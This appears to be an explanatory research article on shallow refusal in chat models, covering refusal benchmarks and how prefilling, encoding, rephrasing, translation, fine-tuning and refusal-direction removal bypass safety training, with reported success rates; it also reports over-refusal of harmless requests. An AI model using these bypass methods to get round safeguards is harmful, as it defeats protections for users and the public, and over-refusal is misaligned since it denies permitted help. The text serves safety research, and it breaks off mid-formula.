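# Shallow refusal in language models, and how prefilling, rephrasing, translation and many-shot prompts exposed it

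## Refusal training and the benchmarks that measure it

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers of chat models adopted it in the early 2020s, and it worked very well on the tests they used. The leading chat models of 2023 declined almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when the same request came in another form, sometimes with little changed except the tense of a verb. Both the training and the tests contributed to this problem, because they drew on much the same kinds of input. Most of the measurements come from models of 2022 to 2024, which newer systems have since replaced, so the percentages do not describe current models. It is still just as easy, though, to mistake a current model's good score on one kind of input for good behaviour on every kind.

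### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole continuation as a product of these steps. For an input x and a reply y₁ … yₙ:

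p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all earlier tokens, including those the model has written. Ordinary generation never erases a token.

The user's message is only part of x. Chat software puts it in a fixed layout, after a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions and before a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Normally nothing follows that marker, and the model starts by assigning probabilities to the tokens that could come next.

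To take a harmless example, suppose a developer decides that its model must not give out soup recipes, and a user asks how to make leek soup. For the first token of its reply, the model assigns some probability to tokens that begin a refusal ("I", followed by "cannot") and some to tokens that begin a recipe. Refusal training must shift probability towards the refusal, however the user asks for a soup recipe.

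### Teaching a model to refuse

Before refusal training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining alone gives it little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's pretrained Llama-2-7B and to the chat version that Meta had trained for safety. The pretrained model produced harmful replies to 68.6% of them, and the chat version to none. The figures for Google's Gemma-7B were 85.4% and 2.1%.

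Two techniques account for most of that difference. The simpler is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write example requests and the replies they want, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. Training minimizes the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens yₜ of each reply to a request x. In the soup case, an example pairs the leek question with a polite refusal, and training raises the probability of "I" after the opening marker, "cannot" after "I", and so on to the end of the reply.

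The other technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the recipe that later chat models followed. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labelers. It then had labelers rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a single score that predicted those rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its replies scored higher. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively. Most were in English, and most came from customers of OpenAI's API. The advantage over imitation is that the reward model can score replies that no person wrote.

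Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes applying to safety the method that Ouyang and colleagues had used to train a model to follow instructions in general. Annotators wrote prompts they expected to elicit unsafe behaviour, varying both the topic (crime, hate, unqualified advice) and the style of the question, and then wrote the safe reply the model should have given. After only a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model for safety. The paper prints the replies of an early and a late version of the model to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. The early version wrote the email, while the late one opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and explained why such emails are wrong.

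Meta's annotators tried misspelling, metaphor, role play and languages other than English, among other styles, so the training set included more than plain questions. Coverage of other languages was still thin, since English made up 89.7% of the pretraining text and no other identified human language reached 0.2%.

More refusal training also increases over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. False refusals rose as Meta mixed more safety data into training. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as one about a sweet called Christmas Crack.

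Developers have since moved partly away from bare refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces the choice between complying and declining with a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits any safe help in the reply. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, is both safer and more helpful than the earlier o3. By August 2026, a growing line of work trained models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). These methods judge the reply more than the request, but they still train on a particular collection of requests.

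### What a refusal benchmark contains

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests that researchers use to measure how often a model complies. Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature on refusal.

AdvBench comes from the same paper by Zou and colleagues. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to a chat model that had no refusal training and had it write ten similar ones. The paper gives the total as 500, but the list in circulation has 520. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. An AdvBench score is an average over items, so it counts these 24 separately even though they test nearly the same thing. A model that refused only bomb questions would appear to refuse almost 5% of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found other faults in similar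 machine-written sets, including a question that asked whether certain symptoms meant cancer but never listed the symptoms.

HEx-PHI was meant to provide more even coverage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started from the lists of prohibited uses that OpenAI and Meta publish, and collected 30 requests in each of 11 categories, 330 in all. Much of the material came from recorded conversations in which testers had worked on a model over several turns. The team rewrote these so that a compliant model would give the harmful content in its first reply. They also dropped three kinds of prohibited use, including tailored legal advice and high-risk government decisions, because OpenAI's models did not refuse them in practice. This choice suits a study of how refusal breaks down, but the benchmark therefore leans towards topics on which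 refusal training had already succeeded. HEx-PHI is still in use, and *DataShield* (2026) reports results on it as a standard safety test.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is the smallest and most careful of the three benchmarks. It contains 100 misuse behaviours, ten in each of ten categories. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of these themselves and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from two related collections, checking that each was distinct and that a model could carry it out in text. Each harmful item has a benign partner on the same topic. For example, one item asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. The benign items matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open model with weaker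 safety training, refused 9%.

The three sets differ in topics and quality but have nearly the same form. Most items are in English, and most are one- or two-sentence instructions that openly ask the model to write, explain or design something. Each item is the first message of a conversation. The model writes its reply from the beginning, and JailbreakBench forbids attackers from supplying the start of it. In the soup example, all three sets would ask for leek, tomato and lentil soup in the same way.

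### Judges and the attack success rate

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the model complied. If a method A turns request xᵢ into the input A(xᵢ), and the judge J returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise, then over n requests

attack success rate = (1/n) × [J(reply to A(x₁), x₁) + … + J(reply to A(xₙ), xₙ)]

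When researchers send the requests unchanged, A does nothing, and some authors then prefer the name "harmfulness rate" for the same quantity.

The rate is meaningful only when reported with the method and the number of attempts. If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability 5%, then twenty tries produce at least one success 64% of the time. Even rates in the same table can be based on different numbers of attempts. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed reply per prompt, but because Google's PaLM-2 answered with some randomness, they drew eight replies from it and counted a success if any of the eight complied.

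The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. It receives the original request as well as the reply, since harm often depends on both. For example, "a few hours should be fine" is harmless by itself but dangerous as an answer to a parent who wants to leave a one-year-old home alone. The crudest judges search for stock phrases of apology and count any reply without one as compliance. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a model was asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, and wrote an article explaining that large studies had found no such link. The phrase list counted this as a successful attack, but the GPT-4 judge that the team built for HEx-PHI scored it as safe. The GPT-4 judge was given the developer's usage policy, the request, the reply and a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the headline rate. Judges vary a good deal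 in accuracy, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

The choice of judge made little difference on direct requests because models rarely complied with them. Zou and colleagues tested 388 AdvBench requests without any attack and measured compliance rates of 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 8.0% for GPT-4, and zero for two Claude models and PaLM-2.

### One input distribution and all the others

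Let x stand for everything the model has in front of it when it starts to write: the system prompt, the conversation so far, the user's message, and any part of the reply already in place. For inputs that carry a harmful request, let f(x) be the probability that the model's reply to x is harmful compliance. A benchmark draws its items from some input distribution P, meaning certain kinds of input in certain proportions, and estimates

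F(P) = the average of f(x) over inputs x drawn from P.

The developer wants something much stronger, namely that

F(Q) ≤ ε for every distribution Q that users can produce,

where ε is a small tolerated failure rate. A low F(P) is compatible with a very high F(Q). To see how, sort the inputs into kinds, with P₁, P₂ and so on for their shares of the benchmark and f₁, f₂ and so on for the model's failure rate on each. Then

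F(P) = P₁f₁ + P₂f₂ + P₃f₃ + …

Suppose 99.9% of a benchmark consists of direct English requests, on which a model fails once in a thousand requests, and the other 0.1% consists of an unusual kind of request, on which it fails 80% of the time. The average failure rate is about 0.18%, which looks excellent, but a user who sends only the unusual kind will see the model fail 80% of the time. If the benchmark leaves out the unusual kind, the model could fail on every such request without changing its score.

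A larger benchmark of the same sort does not help. When a model fails on none of n independent items, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/n. That gives 3% for the 100 items of JailbreakBench and 0.9% for the 330 of HEx-PHI. Ten thousand more direct English requests would lower the limit to a few hundredths of a percent, but it would still apply only to F(P). Users can choose Q after seeing how the model behaves. Q could even put all its weight on a single input, and nobody can check every possible sequence of tokens. Researchers can instead test kinds of input one at a time.

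Machine learning papers use "held out" for both new examples from P and tests on Q, so the two are easy to confuse. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. This guards against memorization, but the test prompts still came from customers using the same interface to the same service. Zou and colleagues tuned their attack on 25 AdvBench behaviours and tested it on 100 others generated by the same procedure. A held-out distribution test uses a kind of input that was left out of training entirely. For a model trained to refuse soup recipes in English, a question about chowder is a new example from P, while the leek question in Zulu is a test on Q if the training set contained no Zulu.

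Even small departures from a familiar benchmark can change the result. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that some models behaved safely on AdvBench after further fine-tuning but still complied with other harmful instructions. It introduces 400 direct requests, without tricks, in four categories where failures were common. These requests have the same form as AdvBench's and differ only in their mix of topics.

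### Mismatched generalization

None of this would matter much if refusal spread to new kinds of input as readily as a model's other abilities do. Ouyang and colleagues had noticed that their model sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This gave some reason to hope that refusal would spread too.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that a model's ability to answer requests and its training to refuse them need not generalize equally. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model learns many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The paper called the resulting failure mismatched generalization, in which the model understands an unfamiliar kind of input well enough to answer it, but its refusal training does not extend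 to that input.

Their clearest evidence used a standard computer encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models, so the developers had specifically worked on these topics. When the requests were in ordinary text, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did. When both request and reply were encoded, the rates were 34% and 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, stayed at 3%, but this was because it mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear or off the subject. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and OpenAI had found that it responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

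The comparison supports the prediction that scale alone will not solve the problem. Each new ability lets a model understand another kind of input, which gives it another way to fail unless safety training covers that input too. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. In their tests, fixes aimed at one kind of input worked only for that kind. Claude v1.3 appeared to have been trained against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack they tried, along with a harmless role-play request included as a control. It was still vulnerable to several other kinds of attack.

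The researchers acknowledged that they could not see the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only infer from the models' behaviour that safety training had skipped encoded text. They also proposed a second mechanism, competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions and continue text naturally conflicts with its training to refuse. A single attack can exploit both mechanisms. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later refined the scheme by sorting failures according to which domains of language each stage of training had covered. Mismatched generalization suggests testing refusal with inputs that a model handles well but that its refusal training probably left out. In the year or so after the original argument appeared, researchers found four simple kinds: replies whose first words someone had already written,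 requests rephrased in the past tense, requests translated into low-resource languages such as Zulu, and prompts filled with examples of compliance.

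## Why refusal depends on the first few words of a reply

A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request usually differ from the first word. Pretraining alone makes a model good at continuing text, so once it has begun either kind of reply, it will most likely continue in the same way. In a 2024 paper that compared pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, Qi and colleagues argued that refusal training takes advantage of this as a shortcut. It changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's replies and leaves most of the rest as it was after pretraining. They called this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a model that has begun to comply is unlikely to switch to refusing, which would explain why writing the first words of its reply can get it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

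### Refusals that open in the same few ways

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a chat model from Google, began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". To find out how much these phrases matter, Qi and colleagues tested the pretrained versions of the two models, which nobody had trained to refuse. They started each reply with a refusal phrase and let the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. The table gives the share of replies that their GPT-4 judge scored as harmful.

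| Opening supplied | Pretrained Llama-2-7B | Pretrained Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

When its reply began with a prefilled refusal of five or six words, a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers about as rarely as Google's refusal-trained Gemma-7B did without prefilling. This is probably because people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked, so the pretraining text already contains the pattern. An apology alone is less effective because an answer can still follow it. Adding "but I cannot" to the apology cut the share of harmful replies from about 14% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, both without refusal training.

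The experiment shows that a developer could get a good benchmark score by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a reply and changing nothing else. To find out whether real refusal training does this, researchers have to compare the two versions of a model at every point in a reply.

### Comparing the two versions token by token

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

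D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over every token v, of P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of each token's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as P favours tokens that are rare under Q.

Suppose the model that must not give out soup recipes has only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a recipe. The pretrained version gives them probabilities of 5% and 95%, and the trained version gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence of the trained version from the pretrained one is then about 2.9 (in natural logarithms). If, in the middle of a recipe, the pretrained version gives the next recipe word a probability of 90% and the trained version gives it 88%, the divergence at that point is about 0.002.

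Qi and colleagues made this measurement on harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests, one per request, generated by a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For each position k, they gave the pretrained and chat versions of a model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then computed the divergence between their predictions for token k. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, when the chat model's predictions were similar to the pretrained model's.

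KL divergence measures how much training changed a model, not whether it improved the model. Some of the early peak may also come from chat training in general. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between chat models and their pretrained versions fade along the reply on ordinary requests too. The low later values are harder to dismiss, because at those positions the model already had part of a harmful answer in front of it. A model that had learned to stop partway through such an answer would have differed sharply from one that had not.

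The measurement needs token probabilities from both the trained model and the pretrained model it was built from. Researchers can get these for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, but generally not for the GPT or Claude models. The direct evidence for shallow safety alignment therefore comes from fairly small open models. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the safeguards of a later model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also act on the very first output tokens, and that the model cannot keep up a refusal further into its reply. That evidence is indirect because it comes from an explanation of why a method for identifying safety-related tokens had failed on this model.

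### One small factor is enough

The chain of probabilities behind every reply explains how such a model can still look safe. Write a harmful reply h as its first token h₁ and the rest. For a request x,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model produces the reply's first token, multiplied by the probability that it completes the reply given that token. Refusal training can make this product small by lowering only the first probability. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first probability is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts the harmful reply but would always finish it if the first token were already in place.

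The same holds for less extreme numbers. Suppose that before training the soup model opens with a recipe 95% of the time and finishes 90% of the recipes it begins, so it gives out the recipe in about 86% of replies. Training cuts the opening rate to 0.1% but leaves the finishing rate unchanged, so the model now gives out the recipe in 0.09% of replies. A second developer also trains the model to abandon recipes, so that it finishes only 5% of those it begins, and the overall rate falls to 0.005%. On 330 direct requests, either model would produce less than one recipe on average. A benchmark that lets the model write its reply from the beginning estimates the product of the two rates and can't tell the models apart. If something else makes the reply open with a recipe, the first model finishes it 90% of the time and the second 5%.

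Qi and colleagues used this dependence on the first few words to connect attacks that had seemed unrelated. Prefilling supplies the opening of the reply, so the model has no chance to refuse there, and it raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from near zero to over half. The attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 adds text to a request, and a computer search selects that text only to make a compliant opening more probable. If refusal were equally strong throughout a reply, a compliant opening would be much less likely to lead to a harmful one.

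### Why training stops at the opening

The usual training objectives do not specify how far into a reply a model should still be able to refuse. People who write example replies for imitation would not naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the examples contain refusals only at the start. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to refuse later, because it scores replies that the model itself produces. But a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces a compliant opening to a harmful request, so there are almost none to penalize. If the chance of a compliant opening has fallen to one in ten thousand, a run that samples 30,000 replies to harmful requests will contain about three of them.

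Training never reaches the middle of a harmful answer. It does include the later tokens of refusals, yet these seem to teach the model little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the size of the training signal at each token. When the correct next token has probability p, training pushes up the model's score for it in proportion to 1 − p. If a pretrained model gives "I" a probability of 5% after a soup question, the push is 0.95. If it then gives "fulfill" 90% after "I cannot", the push is only 0.1. The refusal-prefix experiment suggests that pretrained models already continue refusals well, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

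To check this, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token. For both kinds of reply, this probability rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Their theorem assumes that the later probabilities approach 1, but the measured ones were nearer 0.5, and they present the data as support for a softer version of the assumption. At 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, so the argument better explains why the signal is stronger at the start of a reply than why later positions would hardly change.

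*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general cause. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive training signal from many terms of the loss, whatever the reply says. The paper applies this to imitation, reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Both explanations may hold, but their predictions differ. On Lyu and colleagues' account, a refusal whose later sentences were hard to predict should produce deeper changes than a stock refusal. If token order alone is the cause, the wording should matter much less.

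### How quickly fine-tuning removes refusal

A behaviour that depends on a few tokens should also be easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tracked the attack success rate at each gradient step (a single adjustment of the model's weights). The rate rose from an initial 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

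The per-token measurements show that the fine-tuned model diverged most from the original on the first few tokens of the harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the chat model gave these tokens very low probability and the later ones much higher probability, so the opening tokens produced the largest training signals.

So far this is a correlation, but the team also ran an intervention. They changed the fine-tuning objective so that it multiplies the signal from token t by a weight,

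wₜ = 2σ(βₜ × [log P_original(yₜ) − log P_current(yₜ)])

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. The weight is 1 when fine-tuning begins. As the current model makes the token more probable than the original did, the weight falls towards zero and learning at that position stops. The constant βₜ sets how soon this happens. The team gave it values of 0.5 to 2 for the first five tokens and only 0.1 for the rest, so the model could change its later tokens fairly freely.

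After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 81.6% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. When the first five tokens were protected during fine-tuning, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%. This is the best evidence that refusal depends on the opening tokens, because both models still refused most harmful requests even though later tokens were only weakly constrained.

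Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but less severely. After ordinary training on summaries of chat conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23.4% of harmful requests, compared with 3.2% when trained under the constraint. The quality of its summaries was nearly the same, but the constraint lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. Harmless fine-tuning barely weakened Gemma's refusals even without the constraint, so this part of the evidence comes from Llama-2.

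### Models that reason before they reply

Llama-2 and Gemma had to start answering immediately. Many later models write out a chain of reasoning first, so their first token has much less influence on whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and five final replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed with one another much more than replies that shared only a prompt, so the outcome depended partly on what the model wrote while reasoning.

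They then looked for where the outcome became fixed, using 32 prompts per model on which the reasoning mattered most. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided the outcome. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome developed gradually. Refusal in the DeepSeek model thus still seems to depend on an opening, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the reply.

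In other models, the weak point is the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no drop. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of these heads brought attack success below 10%. However, they trained the classifier on harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers, so it could have been detecting a harmful topic rather than an approaching refusal.

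Developers can also choose where the decisive tokens go. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They compared each trained model with its untrained version, given the same instructions. The two differed throughout the assessment, most near the decision, and less as the reply went on. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The model still depends on a short stretch of text, but that text now contains an explicit judgment. With one version of the training, Llama's average share of safe replies across five tests built on longer conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but over-refusal on a standard test also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

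*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a larger departure from the 2024 pattern. After safety training that works through the model's reasoning, divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the output on safety prompts and low on general ones. The front-loaded curve therefore results from particular training methods. A model with a flat curve may still fail to refuse from some starting points, because the curve measures only how much the model changed.

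### Recognizing harm without refusing

If training mostly attached a refusal to the start of the reply, the model might still represent a request as harmful even when it complies. Researchers have looked for such a representation in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token and layer. They usually average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can measure how far the activations for any new input lie along it. They can also add this direction to the activations or remove it, and see how the replies change.

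*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that mediated refusal in each chat model it examined. Removing it made the models stop refusing most of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many readers thought this direction also represented harmfulness.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions in the prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. At the last token before the reply, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. To test cause and effect, the team added a question about whether the request could do harm,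 worded so that "Certainly" meant yes. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse the request when the question wasn't added.

They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which fits the finding that such fine-tuning mostly alters the first tokens. Some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had earlier found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of its models.

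The disagreement seems to come from the choice of attack. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed refusal but not harmfulness. Rewording the request suppressed harmfulness, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The model complied with the reworded requests even though they still activated the refusal direction, so activating that direction is not always enough to make the model refuse. The separation between harmfulness and refusal on the prompt side also varied across five model families. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma and less clear in Mistral and Qwen.

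Refusal is more varied than a single direction can capture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of requests beyond a model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B the directions differed substantially, yet adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in almost the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. According to *Minionese* (2026), which extends this research to other languages, Wollschläger and colleagues had already found families of directions that can each control refusal. In reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction worked less reliably and usually lowered performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

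The harmfulness direction needs more caution. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured it at the last token of the instruction and found that the identity of that token could explain the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A direction computed from averages can pick up such incidental differences in wording. Zhao and colleagues' test with an added question is better evidence than their groupings, because in that test the direction changed the model's answer about harm.

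Measurements taken during a reply avoid the problem of how an instruction ends. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal reappeared while a model was writing harmful content, even when it had been missing for the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, whose refusal rates fell sharply once a harmful reply had begun. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in a reply. A simple classifier trained on the activations at that marker told harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the last ordinary token of the reply were much less informative. The models had the information needed to stop, but it had little influence on the next word in ordinary generation.

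## Prefilling the start of the model's reply

A user who can write the first words of a model's reply can start the model partway into an answer it would almost never have begun on its own. The request doesn't have to change. In the soup example, the user still asks in plain English how to make leek soup. The software then puts the opening words of a recipe right after the marker that starts the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

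If x is the request and someone supplies an opening of k tokens, o₁ … oₖ, the first token that the model chooses comes from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, o₁ … oₖ)

The model computes the rest of its reply just as it would if it had written the prefilled opening itself, but prefilling skips the tokens on which refusal training has most of its effect.

Prefilling gives the model an unfamiliar input because refusal training rarely included replies that had already begun to comply. The request itself is as direct as any in AdvBench, so a filter that reads only the user's message should recognize it easily. This differs from the encoded questions that Wei and colleagues used in 2023, where the request itself was unfamiliar.

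### Why developers offered it

Prefilling is an easy way to control a model's output. In spring 2024, Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response* recommended supplying the opening of a reply to steer it towards a topic, fix its format, or keep a fictional character consistent. Prefilling can also remove unwanted text. A program that reads a model's replies may need a bare data record, but a chat model tends to put a polite sentence in front of it. In October 2025, Anthropic was still advising developers that prefilling a single opening brace would make Claude skip this preamble and start directly with an object in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

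Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, gives an even simpler example. The user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, and the developer supplies the start of the reply, ending with an opening bracket. The next token is then very likely to be the letter of an answer, which a program can read without searching through a sentence.

These uses depend on the same ability as the attack. A model that continues sensibly from an opening brace will usually do the same from the first line of a harmful recipe. Developers could not remove that ability without damaging the model, because ordinary generation works by continuing the existing text. They can only teach the model to stop following certain openings.

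Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies, because their own software assembles the whole sequence of tokens given to the model. With a hosted model, users can prefill replies only if the company's interface allows it. An ordinary chat window accepts only the user's message, but a programming interface may accept a conversation that ends with an unfinished message from the assistant.

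Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on the open-weight models of the time. Anthropic had allowed prefilling in Claude's interface for better control, and Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it could be misused in the same way. They cited two papers that had just done so.

### A few tokens against Llama-2

To measure how much a partial reply matters, Qi and colleagues reused the 330 harmful answers from their token-by-token comparison of chat and pretrained models. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each HEx-PHI request with the first k tokens of the matching harmful answer, then let the model write the rest. Their GPT-4 judge scored the results.

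The attack success rate was about zero without prefilling. It rose to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. These are averages over three runs.

The first five tokens, three or four words, account for nearly three quarters of the total rise. Doubling the opening from 20 tokens to 40 added less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. This roughly fits the idea that safety alignment is shallow, because once the opening covers the part of the reply that training changed, making it longer should have little further effect.

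A short opening removed most of the measured difference between the chat model and the pretrained model, which scored 68.6% without one. This comparison somewhat understates the remaining difference, since the pretrained model would probably have scored higher with the same opening.

With 40 tokens prefilled, the chat model still did not give a harmful answer in 43% of cases. If its refusals had depended only on the opening, the rate of harmful answers should have been much closer to 100%. Some of the 43% may be replies in which the model refused partway through. Others may be poor answers, because the judge counted a reply as harmful only if it got the highest score on a five-point scale, and a model of this size often writes vague or incomplete text. The headline rate doesn't distinguish refusals from poor answers.

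### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues then tried to repair the model by training it to refuse after a harmful answer had already begun, a situation its earlier training had not covered. Their training data, which they call safety recovery examples, combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Each example cuts h off after k tokens and continues directly with r. In the soup example, the reply would begin with instructions to wash two leeks and slice the white, followed immediately by "I cannot fulfill your request."

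Neither human writers nor a model that already refuses well would normally produce such a text, so researchers have to construct the examples artificially.

The training minimized

0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

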